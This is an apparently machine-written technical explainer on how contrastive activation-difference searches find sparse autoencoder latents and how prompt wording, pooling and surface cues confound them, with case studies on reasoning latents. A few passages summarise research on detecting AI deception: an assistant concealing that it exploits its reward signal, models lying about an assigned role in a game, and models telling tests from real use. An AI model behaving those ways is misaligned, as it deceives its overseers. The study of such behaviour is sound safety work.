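# Confounds in contrastive activation-difference searches for sparse autoencoder latents

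## How the search works and where it can miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into a large number of separate units. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, French text or a bug in code. The units are called latents, or features in many papers, and the full set in one SAE is its dictionary. A dictionary can hold tens of thousands to tens of millions of latents, too many to read through, so researchers have to search for the latent that matches a concept. A common method is to run the model on some prompts that contain the concept and some that don't, compare each latent's average activity on the two sets, rank the latents by the difference, and inspect those at the top.

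The search takes little compute and often works, but it also misses some latents that are in the dictionary, mostly because of how the prompts are worded and how activations are averaged.

### Activations, SAEs and latents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven Pythia models, whose activation vectors have between 512 and 4,096 entries.

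Searching a model's individual neurons for a concept is difficult because one neuron rarely represents just one thing. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

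An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder gives latent $i$ the activation

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a direction and $b_i$ an offset, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, with one direction $d_i$ per latent and a constant vector $c$:

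$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$. The left-hand term rewards an accurate copy. The right-hand term charges for every unit of activation, which pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token. (Some newer SAEs enforce this differently, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.)

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity at that layer may be missing from the dictionary, and no search over latents can find it.

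This training does not assign meanings to latents, so they are labelled afterwards, usually by another language model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives ten phrases that activate a latent and ten that don't. From these twenty phrases, it guesses what the latent represents and writes a short description, such as "mentions of dogs".

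### The search, step by step

1. Write positive prompts, which contain the concept, and negative prompts, which do not. The negatives decide what the search is really about. Gurnee and colleagues give the case of politicians: if the negatives are names of other people, a unit for anything political will look like a unit for politicians, and if the negatives are random tokens, a unit for people in general will.
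2. Run the model on every prompt, take the activation vectors at one layer, and encode them with the SAE. Each latent now has one number per token.
3. Pool: reduce those numbers to one per prompt, by taking their mean, sum or maximum, or by using only the last token.
4. Average each latent's pooled activation over the positive prompts and over the negative prompts, and subtract.
5. Rank all the latents by the result and keep those above some cutoff.
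6. Read the labels of the survivors, or better, the texts on which they are most active.

In symbols, with $P$ and $N$ for the sets of positive and negative prompts and $a_i(x)$ for latent $i$'s pooled activation on prompt $x$, the mean activation difference is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_i(x)$$

Papers differ at nearly every step of the search. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses only the last token, ranks latents by absolute difference, and keeps 16 or 128 to train a classifier on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) takes the maximum over tokens, divides the difference by the spread of the activations, and keeps the top 100. Many of the resulting "reasoning" latents turned out to respond to a few particular tokens. *Look But Don't Touch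 with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the method to image generators and divides each latent's mean by the sum over all latents before subtracting.

The choice of pooling can decide the result. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing using only the last token of each text. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation did this well, with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) It worked because the machine-written texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space.

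Averaging activations over more tokens can hide a difference between two sets of responses. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post by an independent researcher, compares 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, in which an assistant either hides or admits that it has learned to exploit flaws in its reward signal. When activations were averaged over the response tokens, 43 latents differed by more than chance would explain, but the effect disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. The post averages the model's activation vectors before encoding them, so any signal confined to a few tokens is diluted before it reaches the SAE.

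### Where the method came from

The subtraction is older than its use on SAEs. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, looked for which of the 768 entries in a multilingual model's word vectors encode grammatical properties such as number or tense. Existing methods trained a classifier and ranked the entries by its weights or its performance, which mixed up the classifier's quality with the ranking's. Antverg and Belinkov instead used a method without a classifier. They averaged the vectors for, say, singular words and for plural words, then ranked the entries by the absolute difference between the two averages.

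Gurnee and colleagues tried to predict a property of the text from as few neurons as possible, a method they called sparse probing. The mean difference was one of several scores they used to pick the neurons. With a single neuron, it reached an average F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.832. Four more elaborate methods scored between 0.818 and 0.832, and randomly chosen neurons scored 0.573. The mean difference took 0.3 seconds to compute, while the slowest method took 53. They recommended using it when speed matters most, and perhaps following it with a slower method.

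That near-tie is weaker support for the search than it looks. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues cut each layer down to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference (50 for the slowest method) before comparing the methods. A layer of these models has between 2,048 and 16,384 neurons, so in the largest model the other methods could select only from the top sixteenth of the mean-difference ranking. Any useful neuron ranked below that cutoff was excluded. The goals also differ. A neuron that tracks something merely correlated with the label can improve a classifier, but it doesn't help someone looking for the latent that represents a concept.

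Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic started contrasting prompts because they needed a practical way to find relevant latents among millions. Their simplest method was to run a single prompt and look at the most active latents, which can be enough for a concrete concept. For example, on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were latents for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

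The top latents on a prompt often reflected its syntax, its punctuation or particular words in it. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". Several of the latents with the highest average activation fired on the marker that opens the text. Excluding those, the top three were a latent for wanting to be alone, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone". A latent for sadness was not in the top three, even though it had one of the two largest effects on the model's answer.

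Templeton and colleagues moved to sets of prompts, looking for latents active on every prompt in a positive set. They often added negative prompts and discarded the latents active on those. In one experiment, the positive prompts were four questions to the model about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and the negative prompt was a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts and souls, for an AI becoming self-aware, and for someone insincerely replying "I'm fine". They also included latents for quotation marks and negation, so one negative prompt had not removed all the latents for surface features of the text.

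### A worked example

Suppose the concept is lying, and the prompts are sentences about a car salesman. A positive prompt might be "The salesman knew the engine was cracked, and he lied to the buyer about its condition." A negative prompt might be "The salesman knew the engine was new, and he talked to the buyer about its condition." The dictionary contains a latent for lying, which is the target latent. The numbers below are invented and cover four latents.

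| Latent | Mean on positives | Mean on negatives | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lied" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Dense latent | 40 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Lying (the target) | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Car sales | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A dense latent is active on a large share of all text, whatever the topic. This latent is active on every prompt in both sets, and its activation happens to be slightly higher on the positive prompts.

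The target's means come from two quantities that the average hides. Its firing rate, the share of prompts on which it is active, is 90% on the positives and 5% on the negatives. Its strength when active is 2 in both cases. On all the other prompts its activation is zero, so its average over a set is simply the firing rate times the strength: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The same holds for every latent. Writing $p$ for the firing rate and $m$ for the mean strength when active, with plus and minus signs for the two sets,

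$$D_i = p_i^{+} m_i^{+} - p_i^{-} m_i^{-}$$

The target is an excellent detector of lying by any normal standard, but it ranks third. Even if it fired on every positive prompt and no negative one, its score would be only 2, because a latent's score can't exceed its average strength on the positive prompts. It would still rank below a latent for one word and a latent that barely distinguishes the two sets.

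A researcher who reads the top ten latents will still find the one ranked third, but a researcher who reads only the top two will miss it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a cutoff this tight, selecting the two latents at each layer that differ most between truthful and deceptive instructions. A real dictionary also has far more than three competing latents, since every word that appears more often in one set than in the other can bring latents of its own into the ranking.

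Subtraction still helps here. Ranking by activation on the positive prompts alone would put the dense latent first, followed by "lied", car sales, and lying. Subtracting removes car sales entirely and shrinks the dense latent's lead from 40 versus 1.8 to 4 versus 1.7.

Anthropic's filter checks only whether a latent is on or off. It would remove both the dense latent and car sales, since both are active on the negatives, but it could also remove the target, which is inactive on a tenth of the positives and active on a twentieth of the negatives. If these errors are independent, the target passes a strict filter about 62% of the time with four positive prompts and one negative, and about 4% of the time with twenty of each. A strict filter therefore suits a handful of prompts, which is mostly how Templeton and colleagues used it, and averaging is the natural replacement for larger sets.

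The search can also ignore activation strength and compare only firing rates. Jiang and colleagues do this to find differences between collections of documents, and *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) does it to link latents to eleven concepts. In the salesman example, the target would then score 0.85 and the dense latent 0. The latent for "lied" would still rank first, with a score of 1, because it separates these two sets of sentences perfectly.

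The example assumes that lying has a single latent, which makes the search easier. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts across several latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. For deception, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 latents whose labels matched words like "lie" or "deceit", though some of those matches may be accidents of wording. If five narrower latents split the target's activations equally and never fired together, each would fire on 18% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, and would score 0.34 instead of 1.7. The search would then be less likely to find any of them, even though the dictionary would represent lying in more detail.

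### Five ways to come back empty-handed

A researcher might see nothing about lying in the salesman list for any of five reasons. One is that the dictionary has no latent for lying. The other four lower the search's recall, which is the probability that it finds a target latent when the dictionary contains one.

The dictionary may have no latent for lying, as is the case for some other concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. That figure may be too low, because they checked the labels of only the five most active latents on the last token of a prompt and would have missed a borough whose latent ranked sixth. Lying could also be spread across too many units for any one of them to represent it. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron using true and false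 factual statements, small sets of neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until they used about a thousand. They suspected that even this classifier was detecting the model's reaction to an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

The search can also miss a latent that exists but does not fire on these prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identifies the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French versions of the sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire at all on the French phrase itself. A search with French prompts could not have found it. Smaller changes than a new language can also stop a latent from firing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that are active for a noun but become inactive when compatible adjectives are added. In the salesman case, the dictionary's latent might fire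 when the model itself is about to say something false, but not when it reads about a salesman doing so.

There is some evidence of such a gap for deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models in a game where winning meant lying about their assigned role, and checked a public set of SAEs for latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most stayed inactive on transcripts that contained plain lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. These latents may represent talk about deception, which a liar has reason to avoid. The labels may also be wrong, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

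The subtraction can also cancel a latent that is active on both sets. In the example, this usefully removes the latent for car sales. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) relies on the same cancellation to remove the effects of the subject field when comparing a model fine-tuned on harmful answers with one fine-tuned on harmless answers from the same field. But the target latent can cancel too. If the negative prompts had the salesman plan a lie and then decide against it, the latent for lying might well fire on both sets, and its score would fall towards zero.

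The target latent can have a clearly positive score and still be outranked, as it is in the table. A possible real example comes from DeLeeuw and colleagues, who gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, grouped the results by whether it made the trade or refused, and ranked latents by the absolute difference in mean activation. The top latents they list had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They interpret these as a sign that the SAE captures patterns of ethical decision-making. It seems more likely that the two groups differ in how much trading they contain, which would put trading latents at the top of the list whether or not the SAE has a latent for deceit.

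Finally, the latent may rank above the cutoff, but the reader may overlook it because its label is misleading. One dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues is about whether a text concerns Italy. The best single latent for it had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone skimming the labels for Italy would have skipped it. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by writing new labels for the top 200 latents before drawing conclusions from them, but this doesn't help with latents ranked lower.

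## Surface differences between the two sets of prompts

In the salesman example, the latent for the word "lied" outranked the latent for lying because every positive prompt contained the word and no negative prompt did. A surface cue is a word, format, style, topic or length that differs between the two sets but isn't the target concept. A researcher may mistake a cue's latent for the target, or cue latents may fill the top of the list and push the target below the cutoff. Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly can expose a mistaken identity, but it can't recover a target below the cutoff, because the researcher doesn't read the texts for that latent.

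### When the cue and the concept always appear together

Let $z$ be 1 if a prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c$ do the same for the cue. Suppose a latent's average activation on a prompt is $\alpha z + \beta c$, so that $\alpha$ measures its response to the concept and $\beta$ its response to the cue. If a share $q^+$ of the positive prompts and a share $q^-$ of the negative prompts contain the cue, the latent's mean activation difference is

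$$D = \alpha + \beta\,(q^+ - q^-)$$

When the cue is in every positive prompt and no negative prompt, this becomes $\alpha + \beta$. A latent that responds only to the cue gets the same score as one that responds only to the concept, if both respond with strength 5. More prompts of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the sum but don't separate its two terms. Switching to firing rates or a standardised score doesn't help, because no prompt in the data has the cue without the concept or the concept without the cue.

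A surface cue can distort the ranking even if it doesn't perfectly separate the two sets of prompts. The "lied" latent scored 5 and the target latent scored 1.7. If only half of the positive prompts used the word "lied", its latent would score 2.5 and still rank above the target. It would rank below the target only if fewer than 34% of the positive prompts used the word.

Examples of good and bad reasoning can also differ in surface features. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) divided a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning into high-reward and low-reward examples and trained an SAE on the activations. A small subset of its 16,384 latents separated the two groups well. But 99% of the high-reward examples had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Three structural cues (length,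 a properly closed reasoning block and a boxed answer) separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70 without using any activations. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that their latents mostly track whether a solution is complete.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured how strongly such a cue can affect a classifier meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. She trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions as the test prompts and real users' chat messages of matched length as the ordinary ones. The classifier labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat messages. When she had another model rewrite the chat messages in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting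 the original messages in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to layout.

After Devbunova retrained the classifier on data in which both kinds of prompt came in both formats, the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. The activations therefore held some information beyond format that the original classifier had not used. It is less clear how much of that information concerns evaluation, because all the casually worded test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, which the classifier may have learned to recognise. These classifiers use whole activation vectors rather than ranking latents, but the ambiguity in the data is the same.

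### Searching for reasoning

Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the confound in an SAE search when they looked for latents that represent reasoning. Their positive texts were written-out reasoning from two collections, one with 1,000 hard maths problems and the other with about 6,000 questions on many subjects. The negative texts were passages from the Pile, a large collection of general writing. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them to 64 tokens.

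They ranked latents by Cohen's d, the difference in mean activation divided by the spread of the activations, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 configurations. The configurations covered six models, several layers and both reasoning collections, and two used other ranking scores. In the 14 main configurations, the top 100 had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. They could have reported a hundred reasoning latents per configuration on that evidence alone.

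Next they tested whether a few words were enough to activate these latents. They found the tokens and short phrases in the reasoning texts that activated each latent most, and inserted some of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting two-word phrases. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classed each latent by the largest increase in activation that any of the eight methods produced. The shares below combine the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations.

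| Class | Increase after insertion (Cohen's d) | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues add up the top three classes and report that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to inserted tokens, depending on the configuration. Their supplementary runs widen the range to 43% to 96%. These totals include small effects, and the share of candidates with a large effect varies more. It was 66% in one configuration of Gemma-3-4B but 1% or 2% in Gemma-2-2B, where most of the responsive latents were in the weak class.

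They also compared activation levels in one configuration of Gemma-3-12B. Inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts, which they describe as parity. But a few very high values dominate these averages. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so inserting tokens closed only about a third of the gap in medians.

### Writing counterexamples

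The context-dependent latents could still represent reasoning, so Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. For each latent, Gemini received the top tokens and several texts that activated the latent strongly, guessed what pattern it detects, and then wrote false positives and false negatives. A false positive had to fit the guessed pattern, contain no reasoning, and activate the latent to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A false negative had to reword one of the latent's top reasoning texts and keep activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

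None of the 248 latents analysed in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 in the supplementary runs. One latent in Gemma-3-4B was active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It fired on text about first needing to wipe crumbs off a table, but not on a reworded solution that still subtracted one lost stamp from six. Another fired on words for steps in a sequence, whether the steps were for solving an equation or painting a room.

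As a further check, they steered the model with the top three latents from one configuration of Gemma-3-12B. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activation vectors while it generates text. They tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Latent steered | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
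|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but the table shows that steering with latent 1053 lowered the model's GPQA accuracy by 24 points, to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering was strong, at twice the latent's highest activation on reasoning texts, and may have broken the model's output. Ma and colleagues didn't report steering with random latents for comparison, so the drops in accuracy don't show whether these latents have a role in reasoning. The lack of improvement is also weak evidence against such a role, since the model already reasoned step by step without steering.

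### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect cues at the top of such a list. They write the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue found in all reasoning texts, such as "wait". The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies between texts, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is normally distributed, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and has an average squared length of 1, so the varied part has an average squared length, or energy, of $b^2$.

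The dictionary in this model is ideal. It has one latent for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles, and could reproduce $h$ exactly. The SAE then picks the activations $z$ that minimise $\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, where the columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions. Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into a separate one for each latent. If $x_i$ is the true amount of direction $i$ in $h$, the latent's activation minimises

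$$(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$$

For a positive $x_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z_i = x_i - \lambda/2$, or zero if $x_i$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Negative values shrink towards zero in the same way. The sparsity penalty therefore reduces the size of every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

The cue lies entirely in one direction, so it pays this charge once. The varied part is spread over $k-1$ directions, each with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As the number of directions grows, the pieces get smaller and most of them fall below the threshold. With $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$, which is the threshold divided by the typical size of a piece, the theorem is

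$$\text{average energy retained} \;\le\; b^2 \cdot \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

Take $\lambda/b = 0.5$, which puts the threshold at $0.25b$. With 16 varied directions, a typical piece is also $0.25b$, so $u = 1$ and the bound is about 48% of $b^2$. With 100 directions, a typical piece is $0.1b$, so $u = 2.5$ and the bound is 1.4%. The bound is loose. The proof also gives an exact value,

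$$2b^2\left[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)\right]$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, and this comes to about 15% of $b^2$ for 16 directions and 0.24% for 100. A cue that starts with the same energy, $a = b$, keeps $0.75^2$, or 56%, however many varied directions there are. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations. If $K$ is fixed, the share of the varied part that survives shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows.

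The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about reasoning. The vector $g$ averages to zero, so by assumption reasoning texts have nothing in common except the cue. If reasoning also had its own direction, active in every text, that direction would behave like $v_1$ and survive just as well. The theorem shows that an SAE tends to lose a concept that has no stable direction, but not that reasoning is such a concept. A trained SAE also learns its directions from the data, and could learn a latent for each common way of reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments rather than a description of real SAEs, which seems right.

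### Testing the conclusion

The experiments are good evidence that the top of this list consists mostly of latents for wording and style. They are weaker evidence about whether the dictionaries contain a reasoning latent.

Worked maths solutions and general writing differ in topic, vocabulary, format and authorship as well as in reasoning, and each of these differences can push its own latents into the top 100. In the six Gemma-3 combinations of model and layer, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents. Lists dominated by latents for reasoning in general should overlap more. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens makes the problem worse, because only a few sentences remain and a latent for abandoning a failed approach, for example, may have little to respond to.

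Chance can't explain much of the result, even though each latent is classed by its strongest response over eight insertion methods. With 500 passages in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so if inserting tokens had no effect, fewer than 1% of latents would reach 0.2 with any of the eight methods. The rule does make the test lenient, since a latent counts as token-driven even if it responds to only one of the eight. It would also have helped to insert random tokens for comparison, because some latents might react to any stray words at the start of a passage. That position was the most effective for about 70% of latents in the configuration where Ma and colleagues report this.

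Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning latent strictly. It must fire reliably on reasoning, even when the reasoning is reworded, and must not fire on other text that uses the same phrases. Many useful latents for simpler concepts would fail a test like this. The "living room" latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found is nearly perfect in English but doesn't fire on the French phrase, so a translation would count as a false negative. Ma and colleagues don't report running their procedure on latents whose meaning is well established, so nobody knows how often it would wrongly reject one.

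Some of the false positives are also debatable. In one, a person assembling a bookshelf works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes near the edge, and in another, someone looks up the recommended tyre pressure and tries to figure out which tyre is low. Ma and colleagues count both as text without reasoning, but they look like ordinary practical reasoning. The latent that fired on them might represent first-person planning, which is narrower than reasoning in general but broader than the presence of a particular word.

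Finally, Ma and colleagues examined only the top 100 latents, which is 0.6% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 0.15% of the largest one they used. They would not have tested a reasoning latent that ranked lower. They limit their conclusions to the candidates they studied and say that reasoning may also be spread over many latents.

### A contrast that holds the questions fixed

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a better-controlled contrast. They gave the model the same 1,000 grade-school maths problems under two prompts. One asked for the answer without explanation, and the other asked the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Since both sets contain the same questions, a difference in topic can't produce the ranking.

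They measured each latent at the first generation step, before the model had written any reasoning, so a latent couldn't score highly by responding to words like "wait" or "therefore" in that reasoning. They ranked latents by the absolute difference in mean activation between the two sets of prompts. They then steered with each top candidate separately on training problems and kept the ones that helped. In the final test, they steered only at the first generation step. The table gives accuracy on the test set of GSM8K, the benchmark that also supplied the training problems.

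| Model | Latents steered | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

These effects are large, and in Llama-3.1-8B they are specific to the chosen latent. Steering that model with randomly selected latents gave an average accuracy of 26.1%, barely above the 24.5% without steering. On a logic task, steering raised accuracy by 5 to 27 points in five of the six models. On GPQA, it made little difference or lowered accuracy.

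He and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the questions benefiting little from step-by-step reasoning, since the chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy there too. But a length limit may be responsible. In both Qwen models, chain-of-thought answers on GPQA averaged 508 to 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut the answers off. When they tested a reasoning model whose answers ran to more than 3,500 tokens, both steering and chain-of-thought prompting raised its GPQA accuracy.

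The prompts still differ in wording. The chain-of-thought prompt for the Llama models calls the model a logical reasoning assistant, lists three numbered steps and specifies a format for the final answer. Other prompts were used to test whether the latent in Llama-3.1-8B simply tracks this wording. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" also activated it. A prompt that asked for a restatement of the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but without any calculation, activated it even less than the direct prompt did. This is good evidence that the latent does not track step-by-step formatting.

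The latent that He and colleagues steered in Llama-3.1-8B could be one for starting an explanation. Steering changed the model's most likely first word from a number or a dollar sign to "Let", as in "Let's". A model that has begun with "Let" will probably go on to work through the problem, and this alone could raise its accuracy. Forcing the model to begin with "Let", without steering, would show how much of the gain comes from the first word. They don't report doing this, and steering with random latents doesn't test it, because a random latent is unlikely to make the model open with an explanation.

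They also subtracted 25 of the selected latents from Qwen3-4B throughout its chain-of-thought answers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers stayed about the same length. This suggests the latents affect more than whether the model writes an explanation. But the paper reports no comparison with 25 other latents of similar activity, and removing that much from every token might damage almost any ability.

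The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues steered a model that was already reasoning step by step, whereas He and colleagues got their large gains in models prompted not to. When He and colleagues steered models with a chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy on GSM8K changed by less than 5 points. They also found that the Llama-3.1-8B latent was no more active on correct answers than on wrong ones, and they interpret the latent's activity as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode. The evidence supports the view that the latent makes the model start working through a problem in writing, which is a narrower concept than the one Ma and colleagues tested for.

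This latent also shows that a mean difference can be a poor measure of a latent's effect. It can triple a model's accuracy, but it might not have made Ma and colleagues' list. On 200 problems, its highest activation in the first 20 steps averaged 0.10 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with the direct one. The correlation between this activation and prompt type was only 0.14, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.3. That is about the minimum Ma and colleagues required and far below the average of their top 100, though the comparison is rough because the texts and the pooling differ.

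### Cues and constituents

Some of the differences counted as cues so far may be part of the concept itself. In the positive salesman prompt, the salesman "knew the engine was cracked, and he lied to the buyer about its condition". The word "lied" is a cue, because he would still be lying if the sentence said instead that he told the buyer the engine was in perfect condition. His knowledge of the crack is part of lying, because without it he would just be mistaken. A latent for knowing that something is false would therefore differ between the sets, and a researcher looking for lying should want to see it.

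Inserting tokens can't by itself show whether a latent responds to a concept or only to words associated with it. Adding "Golden Gate Bridge" to an unrelated passage will activate a latent for the bridge, but this isn't a confound, because the passage now mentions the bridge. Activation is evidence against an interpretation of a latent only when the inserted words don't introduce the concept. Adding "therefore" to a random web page clearly doesn't introduce reasoning, but "wait" is harder to judge, because reasoning models often write it when they stop to reconsider.

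Suppressing words associated with backtracking tests whether models need them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely while a model solved maths problems. Accuracy hardly changed, and the answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocked similar words completely and also got shorter answers with acceptable accuracy. The words therefore seem dispensable, but the models may still have reconsidered their work using different words, so these results don't show that they can do without backtracking.

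Other evidence connects "wait" to the reasoning around it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that the word often appears near a sudden jump in the probability of the model's answer. It tends to mark a change or extension of the reasoning when it comes before the jump, and a check of the model's earlier work when it comes after. This is only a correlation, but it would be surprising if the word played no part in the reasoning.

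Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied a model's internal states just before it writes "wait". They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE trained on two models at once, with 32,768 latents. They ranked the latents by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait", and studied the 50 at each end of the ranking. Steering with latents that raise the probability often made the model write "wait" over and over. Among the latents that lower it, one made the model return to its initial approach on a sample maths problem, and another made it express uncertainty.

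On 100 harder problems, the model got 81% right without steering. Steering with three of the latents that lower the probability of "wait" left accuracy between 79% and 84%, while steering with one that raises it reduced accuracy to 61%. The ranking contained both latents that mostly produce a word and latents that change how the model proceeds, and their connection to "wait" was not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

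*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that the model represents the same token differently depending on the reasoning operation it appears in, so the word alone doesn't carry all the information about reasoning. Blocking the model's attention to the earlier text weakened this effect. A dictionary could in principle contain latents for these operations, but a search that contrasts texts full of "wait" with texts that lack it may rank the latents for the word higher.

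Some researchers deliberately use cues to narrow the search. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, steered with latents that are selectively active on reasoning vocabulary, which raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made reasoning 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first keeps only latents that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely, which eliminates over 99% of the dictionary, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the model. Using the selected latents to redirect mistaken reasoning raised accuracy by 7 points. Testing latents by their effects can remove some that merely produce a word, but the keyword filter would already have discarded any latent that drives the strategy without promoting any of its keywords.

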